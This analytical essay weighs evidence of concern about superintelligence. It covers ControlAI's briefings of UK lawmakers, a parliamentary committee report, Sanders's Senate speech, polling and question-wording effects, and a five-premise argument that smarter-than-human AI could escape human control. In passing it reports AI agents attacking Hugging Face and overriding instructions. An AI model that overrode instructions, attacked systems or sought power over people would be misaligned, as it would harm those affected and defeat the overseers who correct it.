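The wording of ControlAI's draft at first put off some of the MPs and staff who saw it. They predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", according to *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026). García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with parliamentarians, had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 126 of them to legislators in person and the rest to their staff. About 42% were for MPs, 35% for members of the House of Lords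 and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

In an earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. She handed them the 2023 statement and let them read the names, because if she had told them on her own authority that AI might cause extinction, they would have asked her to prove it. Some remarked that even Bill Gates had signed. She then explained why the signatories were worried. She also brought opinion polls and newspaper articles to show that voters cared.

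The method relied on deference to experts from the start. The resulting concern can still be sincere, since most people believe in climate change for the same reason. But few of these legislators reached the conclusion independently, so their agreement adds little to the evidence that the experts are right.

Some legislators resisted, arguing that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez replied that scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, had given the same warning, and that some employees had risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out. The reply answers the claim about financial motives, but these people could still be mistaken about the danger.

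### From 100 supporters to a call for a ban

The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get. García Martínez writes that support then grew steadily with the number of briefings and began to spread by itself after 40 or 50 signatures, as supporters introduced colleagues and MPs saw people they trusted on the list. The total passed 100 in the second week of December 2025 (Friedman, 2025, *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*). The supporters included Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary.

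Because support grew this way, the signatures are much weaker evidence than 100 independent opinions would be. The first signatory took a political risk and presumably thought hard about it, while the hundredth could rely on the judgement of the other 99. The same thing happens between countries, since ControlAI begins its approach to legislators in Canada, Germany and the United States by mentioning its dozens of British supporters.

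By 5 May 2026 the list had 125 names, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026). Nearly half of the politicians who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI later signed, up from a third a year earlier. The assessment describes the campaign as one of the fastest of its kind in recent British politics. Its two authors declare a potential conflict of interest because they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI.

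Voters seem to have had less influence than the campaign suggests. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, credits its support "in part" to thousands of messages from the public. But lgonza estimates that the 10,000 or more emails from British subscribers directly led to only five to ten signatures, or 4–8% of the total. Those voters also used ControlAI's own email tool, so MPs who responded to them were responding partly to the campaign.

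Some supporters have aims besides preventing superintelligence. Baroness Berger, a prominent supporter, told Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that companies were racing towards a technology that might threaten humanity's existence. She also complained that Britain was "being left behind" in AI development, and said success for her would include serious investment in British AI. A legislator could sign mainly because she wants her country to depend less on American and Chinese models.

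In late July and August 2026 the published total was still "more than 125", so the list had probably stopped growing quickly. By then the campaign was moving to a stronger demand. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and signatory, introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to prohibit superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. The government rejected the bill as the wrong approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

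The letter is better evidence of concern about superintelligence than the statement, because its only demand is a ban on superintelligence. Fewer Westminster legislators signed it, perhaps because a ban is harder to support or because ControlAI had less time to collect signatures.

Sobel's bill is partly a public statement too. Backbenchers' bills rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue and press the government. The same article describes an open letter from another Labour MP, Darren Jones, who argued that governments must step in whether or not the warnings about superintelligence are genuine.

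### What a parliamentary committee heard and recommended

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, questioned two American professors about AI on 17 December 2025. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, had received an unsolicited book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, and had read only the introduction. He asked the witnesses to rate their concern about superintelligence from one to ten.

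Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, rated his concern at eleven. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the gap between a superintelligent system and the cleverest people would be like the gap between humans and squirrels, according to the uncorrected transcript of *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). He recommended building AI for specific problems, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, and banning general superintelligence. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania, rated his concern at four or five. He was more sceptical that anyone would build superintelligence, and wanted governments to respond quickly to changes in jobs and education that had already begun. But he told the committee not to let his five discourage it from "listening to the 11s".

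The members' own remarks are harder to interpret. Baroness Lawrence called Yampolskiy's account of uncontrollable AI "scary stuff", which sounds sincere. Swayne asked whether people should stock up and build a bunker, but he may have been joking.

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* says British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor block those that pose unacceptable risks. The report focuses on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions made with AI. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* says the report also covers models whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, and cites the OpenAI agents' attack in July as evidence that AI can override instructions.

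Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026) lists the committee's proposed prohibitions, which include manipulative uses of AI, such as subliminal techniques, and the development of very powerful systems, such as AGI and superintelligence. The committee left the details to a public consultation. Including AGI makes the proposal much broader than a ban on superintelligence alone.

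The committee's recommendation and ControlAI's campaign are not independent evidence of concern in Parliament. Sobel chaired the committee when it published the report, six days after he introduced the bill ControlAI drafted. Swayne and Lord Alton, who chaired the December hearing, are also on ControlAI's list of supporters. But the committee also took evidence from witnesses who saw less need for new laws. One was the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection and did not consider AI's challenges to privacy "insurmountable" under existing legislation.

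Sobel's comment on the report also shows how much a politician's role can affect his words. Speaking for a committee on human rights, he said the report was "fundamentally" about people knowing when AI is used in decisions that affect them. Someone who read only that comment would not guess that he also sponsored a bill to ban superintelligence.

### Sanders's speech of December 2, 2026

In a Senate speech on December 2, Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency. He mentioned jobs, privacy and children's well-being, but his greatest concern was the future of the human race. He said that if AI becomes smarter than people, there is "a real possibility" that it could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. He also compared AI with restaurants, which health inspectors close when the food makes customers sick (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026).

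Sanders told senators not to take his opinion on the matter, because he was not an expert but did listen to experts. According to Hindustan Times and Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*, he cited five:

- Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades at 10–20%
- Yoshua Bengio, who said that "we're playing with fire"
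- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called AI systems unpredictable and difficult to control
- Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who thinks humans are unlikely to be in control of AI in ten years
- Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and who said he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill everyone

These are serious witnesses, but Sanders chose only people who were worried. Someone who had heard only Atkinson and Mollick would have been less worried. Sanders's five quotations also cannot establish his claim that most scientists believe AI could surpass humans in the very near future.

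There is some tension in Sanders citing Musk, because in the same speech he named Musk among the billionaires whose decency the public should not have to trust. Sanders could reasonably reply that a warning is more credible when it comes from someone who profits from the product, though the legislators who suspected executives of exaggerating for investors would disagree.

He also cited polls showing opposition to data centres, polls on Congress's failure to regulate AI, and votes in 46 of 47 communities to halt or limit data centres. None of this measures fear of superintelligence, since people can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills. But politicians did have an electoral reason to talk about AI that autumn. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of the voters said AI and data centres had weighed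 heavily on their choice.

Still, Sanders probably believes what he said. He had already written of "a very real fear" that superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet, in a newspaper article that his office republished, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*. He gave another Senate speech on AI in February 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026), introduced his bill in September, and plans to reintroduce it in January. The subject also fits his decades of attacks on the power of billionaires, so his belief about AI and his older politics reinforce each other.

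### Counting how often parliaments mention AI

Researchers at Stanford University searched the records of legislatures in 75 countries and territories for the phrase "artificial intelligence". Bar-Siman-Tov reports that they found it in 1,889 proceedings in 2024, 21% more than in 2023 and more than nine times as many as in 2016. In the United States, committee reports mentioned AI 136 times in the Congress of 2023–24, 84% more than in the previous Congress.

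These counts avoid the selection bias of petitions because they include legislators who love AI and those who have barely heard of it. But they measure attention to AI, so a speech praising it for spotting crop disease counts as much as one about extinction. The 2024 total is also only about 25 proceedings per legislature. Counting mentions of "superintelligence" would better measure concern about AI surpassing human intelligence, though it would still include speakers who mentioned the idea to dismiss it.

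### Signatories and the silent majority

The 93 Westminster names on ControlAI's list in May were split almost equally between the two Houses, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. The signatures alone show only that somewhere between 7% and 100% of MPs were willing to support the statement. lgonza notes that Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law in the 2000s got signatures from 412 MPs, or 64% of the House. That many signatures can show majority support even if every other MP disagreed.

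The signatories are also an unusual group, because they agreed to a meeting or answered an email and then agreed to make their support public. A petition records only agreement, so it leaves out MPs who think superintelligence is a fantasy. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are too polite to call a briefing stupid, so the campaign may not know why many of those it met declined to sign.

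Some legislators who keep silent are probably worried. British ministers must publicly support government policy, which makes it hard for them to sign a letter against it. The 15 former ministers who asked for a ban were no longer bound by that rule. Ministers can still express the fear. In early 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in a speech that García Martínez quotes that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Other legislators had never heard of the problem until someone briefed them, so their earlier silence did not mean they had considered it and found nothing to fear.

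Public positions also change. According to lgonza, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction from AI when ControlAI began its campaign. In 2023 he described himself as "freaked out" by advanced AI. A year later he told POLITICO, for *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, that fear alone was not enough for legislation and that he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop.

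Ansari moved in the other direction. The report of the April roundtable mentions only her concerns about war, energy and the climate. In September she helped introduce the House bill to ban superintelligence, and in November she wanted a ban at the top of the Democratic agenda from "day 1", as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports. She may have become worried after the July attack on Hugging Face, or she may already have been worried in April and talked about something else. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, guesses that many more Republican senators are "quietly sympathetic" to action on AI than have spoken up. He may be right, but their silence is also consistent with opposition.

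## What the public fears, and how question wording changes the answer

Pollsters have asked the public whether AI might wipe out humanity, but they never seem to have asked legislators. They asked Americans several times in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and while researchers at the leading AI companies were warning publicly that the technology could kill everyone. Large majorities said they were worried, but the size of the majority depends on the question and on which answers a journalist adds together.

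In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers fears that AI models will act on their own. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) lists the results of a poll Politico commissioned on the risk that AI will destroy humanity. Common Dreams reported that Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked voters about Sanders and Casar's plan to ban superintelligence. The table adds an older Reuters/Ipsos poll, from Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), because it covered consequences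 that people cannot control.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, by Public First | September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| CBS News, by YouGov | September 16–18, 2026 | 2,051 adults | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do |
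| Quinnipiac University | September 24–27, 2026 | 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35% |
| Data for Progress | September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Do you support a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence? | Support 68%, oppose 25% |
| AP-NORC | Published October 8, 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
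| Reuters/Ipsos | August 2025 | US adults | Are you concerned that AI will have consequences people can't control? | 67% concerned |

The dates and sample for the Quinnipiac poll come from a Korean news report, 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, which gives a margin of error of 3.5 points. The simple formula for a random sample of 1,202 people gives 2.8 points. The published margin is probably larger because it allows for weighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily to make the sample resemble the population.

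### Five things a poll can measure

A respondent can expect AI to surpass people and not mind, or fear it and still oppose a ban. Pollsters have measured each of these attitudes with a different kind of question:

- For *belief*, YouGov (2026) asked whether AI's thinking and reasoning are worse than people's, about the same or better.
- For *concern*, Quinnipiac asked how worried people are about a threat to human survival.
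- For *probability*, Politico's pollster asked how great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity.
- For *salience*, the magazine The Argument had voters name their two most important issues.
- For *support for a policy*, Data for Progress asked whether voters would back the plan for a pause and a ban.

In the YouGov poll, from the end of May 2026, 43% said AI currently thinks and reasons worse than people, and 21% said about the same. Public First, the London firm that also ran Politico's poll, found that 55% of Americans think AI will reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, and that they expect it to be significantly more intelligent by the end of the 2040s. Only 23% think trying to create a superintelligence is a good idea.

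The level of concern a poll finds depends on the answers it offers. When YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 Americans a list of feelings about advances in AI and let them tick as many as they liked, 54% ticked "cautious" and 47% ticked "concerned". Quinnipiac's 73% includes everyone who was "somewhat concerned" about a specific catastrophe. Someone who would not pick "concerned" from a list could easily say they were somewhat concerned about human survival.

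Few voters considered AI a top issue, at least in early summer. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from May 29 to June 3. In the poll, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two. Only about 2% both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two, so roughly two-thirds of those who ranked AI that highly did not call extinction likely. They were probably thinking of something else, such as jobs or data centres.

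Some respondents who said they expect the end of humanity may have ranked it below the price of groceries because they didn't mean that answer, and others because they pictured an extinction centuries away. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, gave the AP's reporters another reason. He mentioned the film *Terminator* and said he didn't know where AI would lead and could do nothing to control it. He worried most about losing his job to a self-driving truck. Jain's "don't care" goes too far, because an issue that a voter ranks third isn't counted.

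AI had become more prominent by November, when more than half of the voters in the exit poll mentioned earlier said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 6%, because the exit poll also included data centres and it is much easier for an issue to weigh heavily than to rank in the top two.

### One poll reported as 17%, 37% or 63%

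Politico's respondents chose between levels of risk. Adding the answers from the top down gives three accurate totals:

- almost certain: 17%
- significant risk or worse: 17 + 20 = 37%
- moderate risk or worse: 17 + 20 + 26 = 63%

A journalist could therefore write that one American in six expects AI to destroy humanity, that more than a third see a significant risk, or that nearly two-thirds see at least a moderate one. Politico chose the largest figure, reporting in a summary quoted by Common Dreams that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". The word "could" doesn't distinguish people who think the disaster is nearly inevitable from those who see a moderate risk. It also describes people who think the risk is small but real, though the 63% doesn't include them.

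Other outlets changed the result further. Landymore's headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), presents an estimate of risk as an emotion. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says in its subheading that about two-thirds "warn of moderate risk", although only 26% chose that answer and 37% chose a higher level. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reports the levels separately and warns against treating majority opinion about extinction as a guide to reality. All these articles report answers from the same 2,064 people. Similarly, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* is a copy of the Associated Press story, so it doesn't add a second poll to support the 64% figure.

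How divided the parties look also depends on which answers are counted together. Blaze Media gives separate results for people on the right and the left, according to how they voted in 2024. On each side, 17% chose "almost certain". For "significant" or worse, the figures are 43% of the left and 34% of the right, and for "moderate" or worse, 72% and 61%. Blaze Media emphasised how closely the two sides agree, which is true of the most extreme answer but less so of the total in Politico's summary.

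Respondents were given no definition of "moderate", so one might use it for a 2% chance of extinction and another for 30%. The survey of security practitioners described earlier avoided this problem by offering numerical ranges, though the public may find it hard to choose between 1% and 5%.

The 17% may also include people who weren't paying attention. Most online polls use panels of volunteers who earn small rewards, and some click through without reading. In a 2022 test of such panels, 12% of respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Careless answers distort estimates of rare opinions much more than estimates of common ones, so the 63% is probably more reliable than the 17%.

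### Why support for a pause runs from 30% to 68%

In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. In the Data for Progress poll, 68% supported the plan for a pause and a ban and 25% opposed it. Both polls took place in September 2026, so a change in public opinion probably explains little of the 20-point difference in support.

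Part of the 20-point gap in support between the two polls comes from how many people took a side. At most 7% of the Data for Progress sample gave no opinion, compared with 22% of Politico's. Among those who did take a side, support was 73% (68/93) in the Data for Progress poll and 61% (48/79) in Politico's, which narrows the gap to 12 points.

The two firms also sampled different people. Politico's pollster surveyed all adults, while Data for Progress surveyed likely voters, who tend to have firmer opinions. In a poll published by Demand Progress (2025), an American campaign group, 76% of adults and 79% of registered voters said AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. That suggests the choice of sample changes results by around three points.

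The proposals also differed. Politico's respondents had to choose between pausing and continuing. Data for Progress described a package that combined a temporary pause, which would end once a new regulator had set rules, with a permanent ban on superintelligence. A voter who liked only one of these measures might still support the package. A ban on superintelligence also wins support easily in a poll, since so few people think building it is a good idea. People with no strong view tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes, which helps a plan put to them for approval more than one of two competing options.

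When Quinnipiac gave respondents the option of slowing AI development down, support for stopping it was well below Politico's 48%. In the full results, reported in Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, 47% wanted them to slow down for the same purpose, 14% wanted the current pace and 5% wanted to go faster. Many of the 47% would presumably have chosen a pause if the only alternative had been to continue. CBS News also found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. The Quinnipiac results can therefore be used to support both the claim that 77% want AI companies to stop or slow down and the claim that most people reject a halt.

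The introduction to a question also affects the answer. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it. YouGov had found 58–61% support across several versions of the question. Rethink Priorities thought its "somewhat more neutral framing" might explain the lower figure. If so, the framing lowered support by 7 to 10 points, which is most of the gap left between the two September 2026 polls after allowing for undecided people and for the difference between adults and voters. This estimate is rough because the effects overlap and nobody has put the two 2026 questions to random halves of one sample.

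Pollsters have tried several ways of making their questions fair. Before asking about any regulation, the University of Maryland's questionnaire (2025) tells respondents that AI has brought new capacities and efficiencies in many fields, and that its programs might cause harm or be misused. AIPI (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, presents arguments before asking whether government experts should test advanced models ahead of release. But its description of the tests has already mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, which puts the argument against testing at a disadvantage.

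In one question, Demand Progress asked whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, giving weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples and mentioning no benefits. Even with this one-sided wording, only 63% of adults said yes and 20% were unsure. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters preferred careful development to fast development, even though the fast option mentioned the rivalry with China. That wording should have increased support for fast development, so the Fox News result is better evidence of public caution than Demand Progress's.

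Poll sponsors choose the questions and decide which results to publicise, so they rarely need to falsify anything. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, also paid for a poll of 2,000 adults that autumn. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI "until safety is proven" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Few people will say they want unsafe AI, and the phrase doesn't specify what would count as proof. Companies also sponsor polls. Ipsos (2026) surveyed about 21,000 people in 21 countries for Google under the title *Our Life With AI*.

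Sponsorship can't explain the whole pattern, though. Quinnipiac has no bill to promote, and in its poll 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. That is higher than the support for any of the campaigners' pauses, because people give up less under safety standards than under a pause.

### Machines, misuse and jobs

Americans are more afraid of people misusing AI than of AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News also found that most people worry about AI models acting on their own, and that even more worry about misuse.

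A third is still a large share to put rogue machines first, and the other two-thirds may also fear them, since Quinnipiac's question allowed only one choice. But many of the 73% who fear for human survival are probably worried about what people will do with AI. A ban on superintelligence would do little to reassure people who fear the misuse of existing models.

Fear for jobs is about as common as fear of losing control. In the August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 67% that it would have consequences people could not control. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it about competing with China.

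*Most Americans Want Government To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, by Rowland, reports on an April 2025 poll of 2,527 registered voters. In it, 33% agreed that AI threatens humanity and that the federal government must regulate it, while 31% agreed that AI will eliminate many jobs without threatening humanity, and that the government must regulate it. Each figure has a margin of error of 2 points, so neither fear clearly leads. The poll gave no option to people who think AI threatens humanity but don't want the government to regulate it, so it can't show how often people with that fear support regulation.

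People worry less about their own households than about the country. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) found that about half of 4,531 adults feared AI might cost someone at home a job. That is well below the 71% who had feared that too many people would be put out of work permanently. Still, losing a salary is a more definite prospect than extinction, and more likely to influence how people vote. Democrats were more worried (61%) than Republicans (47%).

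### Companies, government and the parties

In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 24% had some or a lot. This is awkward for campaigners like Sanders, who rely on warnings from those leaders.

Most Americans are also dissatisfied with the government's handling of AI. In February and March 2026, 65% of a nationally representative sample told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans agreed. AP-NORC found that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and that about four in ten trusted neither party on the issue. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped to deal with AI.

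Voters are split over who should oversee AI, so these complaints don't amount to a mandate for Congress. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry's 28% is hard to reconcile with the distrust Quinnipiac measured nine months later. Opinion of the industry may have fallen in between, or many voters may think that politicians would understand the technology even less.

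WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of voters in a Quinnipiac poll said they would be more likely to back a candidate who supports stricter guardrails on AI. Questions like this leave out the candidate's party, record and positions on other issues such as abortion, so the answers exaggerate how many votes the issue would change.

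### Whether the fear is growing

Comparing polls that asked different questions can suggest very different trends. In May 2023, 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Comparing that with Politico's 63% suggests almost no change in three years. Also in 2023, YouGov found that 46% were concerned that AI would end the human race (18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned). Comparing that with Quinnipiac's 73% suggests a steep rise. Neither comparison is sound, because "threaten" is weaker than "end" and the four polls differ in method as well as wording.

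Results are more mixed when pollsters repeat the same question. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in April 2025 and March 2026 how AI would affect the number of jobs, and the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 56% to 70%. The share who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. If each poll had a margin of error of about 3.5 points, the margin on a change would be about 5, so the 14-point rise is clearly real, but the 5-point rise might be chance.

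From March to September 2026, the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed, despite the attack on Hugging Face and the researchers' warnings during those months. Opposition to a data centre in one's own community grew from 65% to 72%. News about rogue agents may have affected general opinion less than the prospect of a large, noisy data centre nearby.

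Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had improved for two years before cooling in 2026, especially among young adults, so public fear has not risen every year since ChatGPT appeared. In Public First's polling, the share who expect human-level AI by the end of the 2030s barely changed, from 56% one year to 55% the next.

In the summer of 2026, people had the most reason to grow more afraid of extinction or loss of control over AI, but none of the repeated poll questions here measured those fears during that period. Quinnipiac's question about human survival will be more useful when a pollster asks it again.

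### Britain and other countries

British polls show a similar wish for rules. In early 2025, YouGov polled British adults for ControlAI, the group that later collected legislators' signatures. It found that 60% favoured outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI and 87% favoured a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. Many people who favoured the safety law therefore did not favour a ban. ControlAI chose the topics, so the caution about American campaigners' polls applies here too, but the 27-point gap is more informative than either figure alone because both questions had the same sponsor.

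In April 2026, King's College London (2026) ran a more general survey of 2,000 British people aged 16 and over. 41% said they were afraid of AI, and 24% thought it was positive for humanity. Between a quarter and a third answered "don't know" to each question about AI's benefits.

Worry about AI varies widely outside the English-speaking world. Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. It randomizes the order of the first two answers to avoid favoring either. When Pew asked people in 25 countries the same question in 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were mainly concerned, but only 16% of South Koreans were. South Koreans use a lot of advanced technology, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the difference. However, the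 question is about daily life, and someone who is happy with a translation app may still fear superintelligence.

### Do respondents have an opinion to report?

The most serious objection to all these percentages is that people answer questions they have never considered. In the late 1970s, researchers in Cincinnati asked residents about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third of them gave an opinion. Superintelligence may be only slightly more familiar. In Public First's polling, 44% of Americans said they had not known that leading AI companies were trying to build it.

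Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), based on a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, concluded that using AI seems to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. Elon University's *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035* found the public more likely than experts to say they didn't know how AI would affect people, an answer they can give only if the poll offers it. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* argues that multiple-choice questions reduce people's contradictory feelings to a single figure. The criticism is fair, though Slingshot has a commercial interest in it because it sells polls in which people answer in their own words.

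Defenders of the polls can point out that different firms keep getting similar answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view in February 2026, and AP-NORC's figure in October was 64%. Pew reported a "not sure" answer, which 16% of people gave, while AP-NORC's three published answers account for nearly everyone. If the worried majority had been mostly people with no opinion, an easy way to say so should have reduced it. Instead, fewer people gave the calmer answers in Pew's poll, where 21% thought AI was moving at about the right pace or too slowly, compared with 35% in AP-NORC's. This evidence is only suggestive because the polls were eight months apart.

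YouGov tested the effect of question wording more directly in 2023. It first asked how concerned people were that AI could end the human race after a question on pausing AI that mentioned profound risks. It then asked a new sample without that lead-in, and reworded the question to let respondents say this was impossible. Concern was almost the same, and only 10% chose "impossible". Still, fear of AI ranked only fifth among the nine possible causes of extinction that YouGov listed.

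Polls can agree even if some respondents have no settled view, because random answers from large samples give nearly the same totals each time. But random answers to Quinnipiac's question would have been spread evenly across its four levels of concern. Instead, 38% of respondents were very concerned and 11% were not concerned at all, so something other than chance pushed the answers towards worry. It may be a considered fear of superintelligence in some people, and in many others a general dislike of AI that they would express whatever the question was.

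There is good evidence that most Americans are uneasy about AI and want someone to restrain AI companies, because the result holds across different pollsters, question wordings and sponsors. The evidence is much weaker on how many Americans think a machine more intelligent than people would escape control. To find out, a pollster could define superintelligence for a random half of the sample, ask everyone the same questions, and interview them all again a month later.

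## The argument from greater intelligence to loss of human control

Polls can show that people are uneasy about AI, but not whether they are right to be. Much of that depends on an argument that campaigners, legislators and heads of AI companies usually give in one breath: AI will become smarter than people, so people may lose control of it. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. AI can exceed people across most domains.
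2. It may do so soon.
3. A system much more capable than people could gain power over them.
4. Developers cannot yet reliably give such a system the aims they intend, or verify which aims it has.
5. A serious failure might be irreversible.

If all five are true, there is a risk that people will permanently lose control of AI, and it may come soon.

Someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away can accept the rest of the argument and conclude that the danger is real but distant. The argument also rests on the assumption that somebody will build such a system and give it freedom to act. In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, urged his industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

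### A risk and not a prediction

The premises concern what AI can, may or might do, so they support only a conclusion about what might happen, not a prediction that it will. If a surgeon warns that one patient in fifty dies during an operation, one patient's survival doesn't prove the surgeon wrong. Likewise, ten years without a catastrophe would not refute someone who had put the risk at 5%.

But "might" is a weak word, since a one-in-a-million chance satisfies it too. To put a size on the risk, one can treat the disaster as a chain of four events: AI comes to exceed people across most domains (A), it is in a position to take power (B), its aims differ badly from the ones its developers intended (C), and people cannot recover (D). The probability of the whole chain is:

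P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

Someone who gives each of the argument's four steps an 80% chance gets 41% for the conclusion. At 50% a step the result is about 6%, and at 20% it is 0.16%. A fourfold difference on each step therefore becomes a 256-fold difference on the conclusion, which is one reason well-informed people give such different odds.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive events can easily give too low a figure. Each later probability must be estimated on the assumption that the earlier events have already happened, and developers who have badly misjudged a powerful system's aims are also more likely to mishandle the recovery.

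### Whether AI can exceed people, and how soon

The brain is a physical object of limited size and speed, and nothing known about physics or biology makes it the best possible thinker. Machines already beat it at a growing number of tasks, sometimes sooner than experts expected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of experts on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. Common Dreams reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had worked out with the company's model Claude.

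Forecasts of when AI will exceed people at everything are much less reliable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a large 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, and that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Most of the 69-year gap probably comes from how the questions were worded.

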